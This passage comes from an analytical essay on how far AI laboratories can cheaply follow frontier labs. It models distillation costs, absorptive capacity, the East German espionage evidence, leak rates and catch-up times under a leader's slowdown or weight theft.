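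The answers used for distillation cost little. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens cost $2 million, little more than 1% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in nine months of 2025. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute. A laboratory with money but too few chips can pay an American company to do some of the computing, and avoid committing to a large cluster of its own. For a country under export controls, saving chips may matter more than saving money.

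### Waiting is different from copying

Some of a follower's savings come from training later rather than from copying the leader. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls every year as researchers find better methods and assemble better data. A laboratory that trains a model today therefore pays less than one that trained an equally good model a year ago, even if it has never seen the older model.

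How much a follower saves depends on how fast the compute requirement falls, and estimates of that rate vary. An older paper, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, or falls a little less than threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also estimated about threefold, by taking the falling price of running open models and removing the part due to cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists these alongside a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

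Other estimates differ widely from these. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed falls sixtyfold a year, based on which model had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. One commenter called sixtyfold an overestimate, but also called threefold too low for a laboratory that is catching up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates an improvement of several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions can move an estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

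If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, then waiting *m* months divides the compute bill for a given level of ability by

*g*^(*m*/12)

R1 gives a rough test of how much of a follower's saving comes from waiting. Most of its compute went into its base model, which DeepSeek released in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o. The table shows how much waiting alone would save over four months and over seven, and how much of R1's apparent tenfold saving other factors, including copying, would then have to explain.

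| Fall in compute per year | Saving from four months' wait | Saving from seven months' wait | Left of R1's tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (Gundlach) | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 3-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 5.3-fold |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, near the top of its range) | 2.2-fold | 3.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 3.9-fold | 10.9-fold | nothing |

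In the middle two rows, waiting accounts for a factor of about two to four. The rest needn't come from copying, since DeepSeek's engineers were good at saving compute and the guess for o1 could be too high.

The last row probably counts some savings from copying as savings from waiting. The models that reach an old level of ability with record-low compute have often trained on a stronger model's answers, so a rate calculated from them includes the effect of distillation. The 1.6-fold rate understates the savings from waiting because it leaves out better data, which Epoch AI suspects is behind most of the improvement. Methods also improve for everyone partly because laboratories publish, so a follower that only waits still benefits from other people's research, but it would continue to benefit if this particular leader stopped leaking.

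Waiting also reduces only the cost of copying old abilities. The compute that goes into frontier models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so a follower that waits a year can match last year's model for less, but by then the leader is training a much larger one.

### A rough bill for copying a frontier model

Together, these pieces give a rough imitation cost ratio for AI. The table sets the leader's cost of developing its models at 100, excluding the cost of serving users. The other columns show what a follower might pay for an equally good model.

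| Item | Leader | Cheap copy | Middling copy | Expensive copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 53 | 4 | 15 | 43 |
| Data and training environments | 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Staff and other costs | 31 | 16 | 23 | 31 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 46 | 90 |

The assumptions are as follows.

- The leader divides its money as Anthropic did in 2025, with 59% of its non-serving costs going on research compute. It divides that compute as OpenAI did in 2024, with just under a tenth for final runs.
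- Data and environments cost the leader 10. This is a guess, because the accounts don't separate them from other costs.
- Distillation cuts the final run to a fifth in the cheap case and to a half in the middling case. In the expensive case it saves nothing.
- For every dollar of its own final run, the follower spends $3.40 on other research compute in the cheap case (MiniMax's figure), $5 in the middling case and $7.10 in the expensive case (Z.ai's).
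- The follower pays a fifth, a half or all of the leader's data costs. The fifth comes from AI Proem's anecdotes.
- It needs half, three quarters or all of the leader's staff and other spending, at the same wages. These fractions are guesses too.
- Both sides pay the same price for chips, and the follower gets no benefit from waiting. The price of the leader's answers is small enough to ignore.

That gives a ratio between about 0.25 and 0.9. Since the leader's 100 includes its failures, the right comparison is with the manufacturing ratios corrected for failed projects, which are lower than Mansfield's 0.65.

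Experiments make up more than half of the difference between the cheap and the expensive copy, so they matter far more than the final run, which is the subject of most public argument. The table is also based on the assumption that a follower with a smaller final run needs proportionately smaller experiments. If distillation shrank the run but not the experiments, the middling copy would cost 61 instead of 46. A follower that started four months later would pay less, about 40 in the middling case if compute requirements fell threefold a year and about 36 if they fell tenfold.

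A follower that also wants to serve as many people as the leader has to add about 39 to every column, which raises the ratios to 0.45, 0.61 and 0.93. These ratios are somewhat pessimistic because a smaller copy would be cheaper to run, but a country that wants AI in every factory and hospital can't avoid most of the cost of serving users by copying.

The actual accounts suggest that the lower half of the range is more likely. MiniMax's 2025 spending, scaled up to a full year and excluding the cost of serving users, was about 5% of Anthropic's, and Z.ai's was about 9%. Those percentages are too low to use as imitation cost ratios, because both companies were matching older Anthropic models, which had cost less to develop than that year's. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) gives the growth rate needed to correct for this. If the two followers were six months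 behind, and the rest of Anthropic's bill grew as fast as its compute, the ratios roughly double to 0.11 and 0.17. If they were a year behind, the ratios are 0.21 and 0.35. These figures still include lower Chinese wages and the benefit of waiting, and they generously assume that the followers' models were as good in every area as the older Claude models. A ratio between 0.2 and 0.6 fits both calculations tolerably well.

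## How much research of its own a copier needs

A low imitation cost ratio helps a follower only if it can use what it copies. The second premise is that a follower can do this with little research of its own.

Leaked knowledge can replace a follower's own research, since the follower doesn't need to repeat an experiment whose result it already knows. But a follower that runs no experiments may not understand the result or notice that it matters. The follower can cut its research budget substantially if leaks mainly replace research, but if it needs research to understand the leaks, every cut also reduces what it learns from the leader.

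### Why learning from a rival takes research

Economists used to treat research as a way to produce new information. In *Innovation and Learning* (1989), Cohen and Levinthal added that firms also do research to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they argued that a firm's absorptive capacity, which includes its ability to recognise valuable outside information, depends mostly on what the firm already knows. For example, they cited a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did.

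Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, restate the 1989 formula. In slightly simplified form, it is

*K* = *x* + *γ*(*x*) × *S*

where *K* is the firm's usable knowledge, *x* is its own research and *S* is the knowledge that spills over from others. Absorptive capacity, *γ*(*x*), is the share of *S* that the firm can use. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises with *x*, so a firm that cuts its own research loses some of the spillovers as well.

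How much research a firm needs depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to use. Cohen and Levinthal expected a firm to need more when the knowledge is complex, builds on earlier findings or isn't written down, and when the field moves fast. The firm's own research adds nothing to its absorptive capacity if anyone can use the knowledge without special expertise or, as Leahy and Neary point out, if the knowledge is impossible to use.

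If firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where a lot of useful outside knowledge is hard to absorb. Cohen and Levinthal tested this on 1,719 business units at 318 American firms, using the survey by Levin and colleagues to measure the sources of knowledge in each industry. Basic science is usually harder for firms to use than applied science, because it is less targeted at their problems. As predicted, firms spent more on research, relative to sales, where basic science was more relevant to their industry. Applied science had no such effect overall. Computer science was an exception. Cohen and Levinthal classed it as applied, but its effect was similar to that of some basic sciences. They suggested this was because the field was moving so fast, which is also true of AI.

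This evidence is indirect. Firms spent as if they needed research to learn, but we can't tell from their budgets how much less they would have learned if they had spent less.

The worst outcome for a follower is what Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. A firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may no longer recognise which new results matter, so it sees no reason to start again. Even if it does recognise them, it has more to learn than before, and rebuilding its expertise costs more. Hiring experts only partly solves this, because they need time to learn the firm's routines and need colleagues who understand their work. Hiring may work better in AI, where laboratories use similar hardware and software and a recruit from a rival has probably done similar work.

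Cohen and Levinthal also suggest that some firms do basic research partly so they can become a "fast second" when a competitor makes a major advance, which makes that research part of the cost of following.

### What happens when a follower halves its research

Suppose a follower receives 100 units of knowledge from the leader and can use half of them. It also does 10 units of its own research, so its total is 10 + 50 = 60. If it halves its own research, it loses five units directly. Its total falls by more than half only if the share it can use also falls by more than half. Whether that happens depends on how absorptive capacity changes with research.

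Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, uses a curve on which the first units of research help the most. With the numbers above, it is

*γ* = *x* / (*x* + 10)

Grünfeld notes that an S-shaped curve may be more realistic, but would make the mathematics of the model much harder. On such a curve, a very small research team learns little because it can't follow the leader's work, and the gains come quickly once the team is large enough. A simple example is

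*γ* = *x*² / (*x*² + 100)

The table shows what each curve implies for a follower that halves its research repeatedly.

| Own research | Share absorbed, Grünfeld's curve | Total knowledge | Share absorbed, S-shaped curve | Total knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 120 | 94% | 134 |
| 20 | 67% | 87 | 80% | 100 |
| 10 | 50% | 60 | 50% | 60 |
| 5 | 33% | 38 | 20% | 25 |
| 2.5 | 20% | 22.5 | 6% | 8.4 |

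A follower that cuts its research from 10 to 5 loses 36% of its knowledge on Grünfeld's curve and 58% on the S-shaped one. But a follower that starts with a lot of research can cut it fairly safely even on the S-shaped curve, where going from 40 to 20 reduces its knowledge by only a quarter.

If Grünfeld's curve is right, so is the second premise. A follower that does 2.5 units of research ends up with nine units of knowledge for each unit of research it does, compared with six for a follower that does 10. On the S-shaped curve, the smaller follower gets only about three. Which curve is right matters a great deal to a follower with a small budget, and nobody has measured the curve for AI.

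Neither curve takes account of how much research the leader does. Leahy and Neary call this feature of Cohen and Levinthal's formula unsatisfactory. They also discuss a formula by Kamien and Zang, in which the outside knowledge that a firm can use is

(1 − *δ*) × *x*^*δ* × *X*^(1 − *δ*)

where *X* is the rivals' research and *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how difficult it is to absorb. Suppose *δ* is 0.5 and the leader quadruples its research while the follower's stays the same. The follower then absorbs half as large a share as before, though this still comes to twice as much knowledge. To keep absorbing the same share, the follower would have to increase its own research as fast as the leader does.

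### Evidence from whole industries

Griffith, Redding and van Reenen (2004), in *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D*, studied industries in twelve OECD countries and found that research mattered both for innovation and for catching up with the technological leader. Workers' education and skills also played a major role, while trade had only a small effect. The finding on research supports the idea that followers need some of their own, but an industry can catch up in productivity for many reasons besides copying, so we can't infer from it how little research a copier would need.

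Some countries may be too far behind to catch up. Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, discuss a growth model in which a country needs more skilled workers the further it is from the frontier. Countries near the frontier benefit from new discoveries, while those without the skills fall further behind. When absorptive capacity is low enough, more discoveries abroad may not give firms a stronger reason to build it. This resembles the bottom of the S-shaped curve. China is clearly not in this position in AI, but it could move towards it if its laboratories gave up research.

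### What East Germany gained from spying

The best direct evidence on stolen knowledge comes from East Germany. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, kept a database of scientific and technical reports from informants in the West, with 189,725 entries from 1968 to 1989. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the reports to estimate what the spying was worth.

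In a working paper with the same title, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) explain that they assigned reports to 16 industries using keywords that Stasi evaluators had attached to each report. They then compared the number of reports an industry received over three years, relative to its output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three years. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They adjusted for both countries' patent applications, the initial size of the gap, lasting differences between industries, and changes that affected all industries in a given year.

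Industries that received more reports caught up faster, but the Stasi may have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway. To check this, Glitz and Meyersson estimated the flow of reports from informants already in place in 1970 and, separately, looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger estimates than the original, though the differences could be due to chance. They also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries, which had no access to the reports, and found no similar effect.

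The published article estimates that, without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The estimate has changed a good deal between versions. In the 2017 paper, the gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger, or about 6% on the published measure. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, which summarizes another draft, gives a gap 9.5% larger. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. All of these figures are small next to the gap itself. On the working paper's figures, West German industry was still nearly three times as productive as East German industry in 1989.

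Stolen knowledge helped East Germany far more in industries where its productivity was already close to West Germany's. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the productivity gap. The same flow of reports narrowed the gap six times as much in the closest group as in the third closest. In the group furthest behind, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. They infer that engineers in the closer industries were better able to use what they received. That is probably part of the explanation, but an industry can have a small productivity gap without strong research. In food and tobacco, for instance, West Germany was not always ahead, and stolen technology may simply have been easier to use.

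Electronics was the Stasi's main target and accounted for about two thirds of the reports that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry. Yet West German productivity in electronics rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the ratio would have reached 6.6 without the spying. Their estimate may overstate the benefit, because they applied the average effect of a report to an industry that was much further behind than average.

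East German firms also needed expertise to know what to ask for. Some gave the Stasi lists of the technology they wanted. In November 1986 the head of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples for a one-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered some of this material between May and September 1988. Most of the gain in productivity came from reports that evaluators rated "very valuable", which were fewer than 3% of those rated. A firm that couldn't pick out those reports would have gained little from the rest.

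The working paper also contains evidence that spying displaced ordinary research. Industries that received more reports later applied for fewer patents. An increase of one standard deviation in reports, which is fairly large but not unusual, went with a fall in patenting equal to about half the East German average. Patents are an imperfect measure because firms may have kept doing research but found it harder to patent work based on stolen designs. But the historian Macrakis, whom Glitz and Meyersson cite, also concluded from Stasi files that East Germany's own innovation suffered as more resources went into stealing.

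Macrakis considered the programme a failure, but Glitz and Meyersson disagree. In their simulation, the loss of ordinary research cancelled only about a quarter of what East Germany gained from spying. They also estimate that the spying brought an economic benefit of about 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. The Stasi's foreign intelligence service had an annual operating budget of only about 31 million marks in the late 1980s (adding East and West German marks together), but that leaves out what firms spent on turning the reports into products.

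Stolen results replaced some of East Germany's own research, and they were most useful to the industries best able to understand them. Over a short period, a follower can benefit from doing less research without losing much of its ability to understand what it copies. A country that replaced research with stolen results for decades would have more reason to worry about losing that ability.

### Stolen designs for complex weapons

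In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that copying no longer works well for advanced weapons. They dispute what they call the "advantage of backwardness", a common assumption in international relations that rising countries can close a military gap fairly easily by using the leader's research without paying for it. Imperial Germany did build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. But Gilli and Gilli say that weapons have since become so much more complex that China was struggling to bring its jet fighters up to the American standard.

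*Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) explains that a country needs long and expensive trial and error before it can make state-of-the-art weapons. Someone who steals the plans for a fighter still has to learn how to build one. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*, Gilli and Gilli said they think industrial espionage and reverse engineering help much less than they used to.

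Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated the argument in *Correspondence*, which appeared in the same journal as the original. An article published by China-US Focus is more optimistic about copying. It holds that imitation lets China spend less than it would on inventing, and produce new hardware faster and in larger quantities than the United States. It accepts that China was still decades behind in some areas, including submarines, and that a country's attempt to leapfrog its rivals can fail.

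A third view comes from *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, 2014 testimony to the USCC, a commission of the US Congress. It attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons to better manufacturing and access to foreign technology, partly through espionage. Outside a few areas such as missiles, China's applied research was not yet good enough to build modern weapons, but its manufacturing was no longer an obstacle. A country can therefore gain the skills to use foreign technology from manufacturing as well as research, as Cohen and Levinthal also argued.

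The two sides disagree partly because they use different standards. Gilli and Gilli ask whether China can match the best American weapons, while the China-US Focus article focuses more on whether copying gets China good weapons sooner and for less money. Both could be right. A fast follower in AI wants to save money and also stay close to the best, so Gilli and Gilli's stricter standard is relevant. But their two examples are a century apart and involve particularly complicated machines, so we need to check whether AI has the features that made fighters hard to copy.

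### Ideas and model weights

AI research has some of those features. Large teams combine many methods that have to work together, and some of what they know is not in any paper. They also need specialized equipment, mainly large computing clusters. A follower that reads about a new training method still needs trial and error to find settings that work with its own data and chips.

In other ways, AI ideas are much easier to copy than fighter jets. Laboratories publish many of their methods, and some release whole models that anyone can examine. A training run takes only months, so a follower learns from its mistakes much sooner than an aircraft maker does. Once the method works, the follower needs chips to run the model but doesn't need a factory to produce it.

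The people who copied AI research quickly in these examples were all already good at the work. The academics behind RoseTTAFold were specialists in protein structure, and DeepSeek had just built a strong base model when it made R1. These cases show that a follower can copy ideas with much less money than the leader has, but not that it can do so with little expertise. Lambert pointed out that distillation also takes research skill, so a laboratory without researchers would waste many of the answers it collected from a rival's model.

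Stolen weights are a different matter, because a thief can run the model with hardly any research. It is as if a spy brought home a finished fighter that could be duplicated at the press of a button. Grünfeld allows for knowledge of this kind, "manna from heaven", by adding a term *m* to the curve:

*γ* = (*m* + *ax*) / (1 + *ax*)

Here *m* is the share of a rival's research that a firm can use without doing any research itself, and *a* is how much its own research helps it absorb the rest. If the firm only wants to run a stolen model, *m* is close to 1. If it wants to learn how to build the next one, *m* is much lower, because working out from the model file why the model is good takes expertise.

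A country that only wants to run stolen or openly released models could do almost no research. Nobody has established the minimum for a follower that has to build its own models from the leaders' ideas. But MiniMax and Z.ai could still learn from the leaders while spending only about 2% and 4% as much as OpenAI had on research compute outside final training runs, so a capable laboratory can evidently manage on a few per cent of the leader's research compute budget.

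That supports the second premise for an individual company, but China as a whole probably needs to do more research of its own. MiniMax and Z.ai can also learn from DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories, and would have less to learn if those laboratories cut their research to the same level. The minimum amount of research needed also probably rises as the leader's research grows and becomes more complicated. A government that wanted to save money could let most of its laboratories rely on copying, but letting the strongest ones do so would be a serious risk, because lockout could make that decision very expensive to reverse.

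## How leakage sets the distance between leader and follower

The third premise is that leaks come reliably enough to keep the follower close. The gap depends on how fast the leader moves, how fast its knowledge gets out, and how much research the follower does itself. A simple economic model of this from the 1960s gives a rough estimate of how far behind a follower in AI should end up.

### Why a follower stops catching up

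Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, wanted to explain why education is worth more when technology is changing. One of their examples was farming, where better-educated farmers tended to adopt new methods sooner. In their model, the technology in use improves at a speed of

*φ*(*h*) × (*T* − *A*)

where *T* is the best technology known, *A* is the technology in use, and *φ*(*h*) is a rate of adoption that rises with education, *h*. Progress is fast when *A* is far below *T* and slows as the gap narrows. But *T* keeps rising, so *A* never reaches it. In percentage terms, the gap settles at the size where adoption only just keeps up with new discoveries.

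In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1997), Barro and Sala-i-Martin reached a similar result by looking at costs. A country far behind has many ideas left to copy, and copying them is cheaper than inventing. As fewer remain to be copied, copying gets more expensive and the country's growth slows. In the long run, discoveries in the leading economies set the growth rate for everyone.

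If this is right, the imitation cost ratio depends on how far behind the follower is. The estimate of 0.2 to 0.6 for AI applies to followers six months to a year behind. A laboratory that wanted to stay only one month behind would probably have to pay more.

Country-level data are consistent with a gap that stabilizes without closing. *Technological Diffusion, Conditional Convergence, and Economic Growth* finds strong evidence that technology spreads to lagging countries, but also that productivity differences persist in the long run because of geography and institutions. Geography matters less for software, though a chip shortage could similarly keep a follower behind.

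### The leak-rate equation

Gan applies the idea to AI and adds the follower's own research. In a simplified version with constant speeds, the follower advances each month by

*a* + *d* × *G*

Here *a* is the follower's progress from its own research, *G* is the capability gap between leader and follower, and *d* is the leak rate, the share of the gap closed by leaks each month. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses a similar equation, without *a*, for a country that imports its AI.

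If the follower is slower than the leader, the gap grows. A bigger gap means there is more to copy, so the follower speeds up. If it is faster than the leader, the gap shrinks and it slows down. The gap stops changing once the follower moves at the leader's speed, *v*, which happens when

*a* + *dG* = *v*, so *G* = (*v* − *a*) / *d*

The leader covers *v* units a month, so dividing the gap by *v* gives the lag in months:

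lag = (1 − *a*/*v*) / *d*

The steady lag can't be longer than 1/*d* months, however little research the follower does. This limit is the theoretical case for the third premise. A follower that falls further behind than usual recovers, because the wider gap gives it more to copy. With a leak rate of 0.1, the follower makes up half of the extra lag in about seven months.

We measure capability in months of the leader's progress, so *v* is 1. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses nearly the same relationship, with 3.5 times the compute giving about 1.9 times the research speed. The table shows the resulting lags for two leak rates.

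| Follower's own research, *a* | Research compute, as a share of the leader's | Lag if *d* = 0.1 | Lag if *d* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.25 | 6% | 7.5 months | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 25% | 5 months | 10 months |
| 0.75 | 56% | 2.5 months | 5 months |

At the higher leak rate, a follower can cut its lag from ten months to 7.5 with only 6% of the leader's research compute. Cutting it from five months to 2.5 takes another 31%. Barro and Sala-i-Martin describe this rising cost of copying, which makes a moderate lag much better value than a short one.

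Halving the leak rate doubles the lag if the follower's research stays the same. To stay 7.5 months behind, the follower would have to raise *a* from 0.25 to 0.625, which takes about 39% of the leader's research compute, over six times as much as before. So a follower that relies on leaks saves a lot of money but is very exposed if the leader tightens its security.

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured *d* for AI, and many combinations of *a* and *d* give the same lag. For instance, the six to nine months reported in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* could result from high leakage to a slow follower or low leakage to a fast one. The table also ignores the help that researchers get from AI models. The leader's models are better, so a follower would probably need more compute than the table suggests to reach a given speed.

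The table also treats the leak rate as independent of the follower's research, which contradicts the evidence on absorptive capacity. Nelson and Phelps avoided this mistake by letting the rate of adoption depend on education. Suppose the leak rate instead follows Grünfeld's curve from the previous section, scaled so that it is still 0.1 when *a* is 0.25:

*d* = 0.2 × *a* / (*a* + 0.25)

A follower that halved its research from 0.25 to 0.125 would now go from 7.5 months behind to about 13, compared with 8.75 at a constant leak rate. If it did no research, it would absorb nothing and fall behind without limit. The ceiling of 1/*d* therefore limits the gap only if the follower does enough research to keep *d* up.

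### What happens if the leader halts

If the leader halts, the follower's own research takes a fixed amount off the gap each month, while leaks take off a fixed share of whatever is left. The follower catches up after

ln(1 + *dG*/*a*) / *d*

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a follower with *a* = 0.25 and *d* = 0.1, which is 7.5 months behind, this comes to about 14 months. At first it keeps moving at the leader's old speed. After 7.5 months, though, it still has 2.2 units to go, and these take more than six months because there is little left to copy.

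Catch-up time depends on more than the lag. The next table compares followers that are all 7.5 months behind but rely on their own research to different degrees.

| Share of the follower's speed that comes from its own research | Leak rate that gives a 7.5-month lag | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 19 months |
| 25% | 0.10 | 14 months |
| 50% | 0.067 | 10 months |
| 75% | 0.033 | 9 months |
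| 100% | 0 | 7.5 months |

A government deciding whether its laboratories should slow down therefore needs to know where the follower's progress comes from. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make this point about "pacing", a deliberate slowdown of frontier development. They argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide China's AI capabilities into those that are homegrown, based on domestic compute, talent and data, and those derived from the United States. The second group includes smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from suppliers, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models to speed up Chinese work.

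This division is useful, but it only roughly matches the two terms of the equation. Distillation gives the follower less and less as it approaches a halted leader. Smuggled chips don't lose value this way, because they speed up the follower's own research. The follower could also keep using the leader's existing models as research assistants. If a third of the apparent leakage in the example were lasting help like this, the follower would keep half its speed after the halt and catch up in about ten months instead of 14.

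tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is relatively fixable. That is a sensible priority for a leader that plans to slow down, although the size of the benefit depends on the same unknown shares.

### Gan's numbers for a slowdown

Gan's scenario assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Both figures come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from a forecasting group, where they are judgments in a worked example. Working backwards from them, Gan calculates that leaks must supply 81% of the follower's initial progress and close 10.6% of the gap each month for both figures to hold.

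The 81% figure is therefore not evidence that Chinese laboratories get most of their progress from American ones. It is also sensitive to the assumed lag. In Gan's constant-speed version, with a catch-up time of 12 months, a lag of four months implies that leaks supply 94% of the follower's progress, and a lag of eight months implies 58%. No leader has halted yet, so nobody has observed a catch-up time that could be used to check these estimates.

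If Gan's assumptions are roughly right, a leader that is six months ahead could pause for about a year before losing its whole lead. It could slow down for longer than that, and would keep some of its lead as long as it progressed faster than the follower could through its own research. In the constant-speed example, if the leader slows to half speed, the gap shrinks from 7.5 units towards 2.5, and the follower's catch-up time falls from 14 months towards seven. If the leader slows to a fifth of its original speed, which is below the follower's own speed of 0.25, the follower overtakes it after about 28 months.

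The leader may need surprisingly little compute to maintain the minimum speed. In Gan's calibration, the leader normally puts half its compute into capability research, and could cut this to about 0.86% without losing first place, because the follower's own research produces only as much as 1.7% of the leader's compute would. But a leader that cut back this far would have almost no lead, and no time to respond to a surprise.

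Parrack is also optimistic about slowing down, but for a different reason. Parrack puts the American advantage in total compute at about nine to one, and argues that it matters more than a lead of a few months in research. A leading American laboratory with 3.5 times a Chinese rival's compute could match the rival's research speed using less than a third of its compute, leaving the rest for safety, security or customers. Parrack assumes a much stronger follower than Gan does, with *a* at about 0.53 instead of 0.13, yet the leader can still slow down considerably. The argument would be weaker if the follower could pool chips from several companies, because comparing single laboratories would then understate the follower's research speed.

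A longer pause also lets the follower catch up faster once it resumes, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months even during a pause. If both countries stop and the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it catches up in 12 months. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7, although the capability gap hasn't changed. A follower that depends less on leaks also catches up faster. When Gan keeps the lag at six months but reduces the share of progress that comes from leaks from 81% to 41%, a follower that resumes at the start catches up in 7.6 months instead of 12.

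A leader that wants more time to pause can try to leak less, and it gains most if it starts early. In Gan's model, halving the leak rate at the start of a pause lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. In the constant-speed example, the same change lengthens it from 14 months to 18. If the leader instead halves the leak rate a year before the pause, the gap widens first and the catch-up time rises to 23 months. If it does so several years before, the catch-up time approaches 28 months.

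These figures assume that the follower doesn't respond. If it increased its own research enough to stay 7.5 months behind, it would catch up with a halted leader in about nine months, sooner than it could have before the leader improved its security. Security can also slow the leader. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* warns that many researchers would quit if their employer moved them to a military base and took away their phones.

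### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The follower can only distil or study a model that it has access to. If the leader keeps each model to itself for *w* months before releasing it, the follower is copying from an older target, and its true lag becomes

(1 − *a*/*v*) / *d* + *w*

In the basic example, a three-month delay increases the true lag from 7.5 months to 10.5, but a comparison of released models would still show 7.5. The ceiling of 1/*d* now applies only to this public lag, and the leader can lengthen the true lag by waiting.

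The estimated gap between leader and follower can change a lot when it includes models the leader has only internally. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a 2026 forum post, put the gap at under two months, setting aside Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, had scored slightly higher overall than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, and guessed that this alone put the true gap at about six months. Both estimates are informal, but the objection is a good one.

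Unreleased models also affect how long a leader can pause. Suppose the leader halts with three months of unreleased progress. If it releases that progress on the usual schedule, the follower catches up after about 17 months. If it releases nothing more, the follower takes 14 months to match the last public model and another year to cover the remaining three units at a quarter of the leader's old speed, for a total of about 26 months.

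In practice, the advantage would be smaller, because withholding a model stops only some of the leakage. People who change jobs still know about unreleased work, and a thief inside the network can still reach it.

### A follower that lacks chips

A follower may know exactly how the leader built a model and still lack the compute to build one like it. The leak-rate equation omits this constraint because it counts every leak as progress.

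Suppose chips limit the follower to 0.8 units of progress a month, whatever it learns. The gap then grows by 0.2 units every month, and more leakage doesn't help because the follower already has more to copy than it can use. A follower that starts 7.5 months behind is 19.5 months behind after five years, and its lag keeps growing without limit.

AI Futures Project makes a similar argument in *Why America Wins*, using estimates from 2024 and 2025. It thinks algorithmic secrets leak so easily that the big American and Chinese companies are all within about a year of each other, and it expects compute to decide who leads. In its scenario, China steals both secrets and model weights but never fully catches up. It stays within three to six months of the lead, partly because it puts chips equal to 10% of the world's compute into a single project, against 15–20% for the leading American company.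 A country can therefore ease the compute limit on its best laboratory by taking chips from the others.

Other estimates combine the effects of chips and leaks. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests that smuggled chips and stolen technology could keep China one to two years behind instead of four to five. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months. Neither estimate separates the two causes, though their effects on the lag should differ over time. Reduced leakage should widen the lag until it levels off, while a chip shortage should keep widening it until the shortage ends.

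### Theft in single large steps

The equation treats leakage as a steady flow, which is reasonable for papers, job changes and distillation. Theft of model weights is different because the thief gets a whole model at once. Parrack says the American lead is "functionally illusory" if a rival can take most of it overnight.

Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model once a year and needs a month to get it working, so each theft cuts its lag to one month. Between thefts, it does its own research at a quarter of the leader's speed. The table shows how its lag grows after each theft, with and without other leaks at a steady rate of 0.1.

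| Time since the stolen model started working | Lag with theft alone | Lag with theft and steady leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| 4 months | 4 months | 3.1 months |
| 8 months | 7 months | 4.6 months |
| 12 months, just before the next theft takes effect | 10 months | 5.5 months |
| 24 months, if the next theft fails | 19 months | 6.9 months |

The lag would rise gradually and drop at each theft. With theft alone, it averages 5.5 months over a successful year, better than the 7.5 months that steady leaks provide, but a single failed attempt leaves the follower 19 months behind. With steady leaks as well, a failed theft does much less harm, because the lag never rises above 7.5 months. The reliability in the third premise therefore has to come mainly from the ordinary channels. Theft is a valuable bonus and might be decisive at the right moment, but a government can't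 plan its research budget around it.

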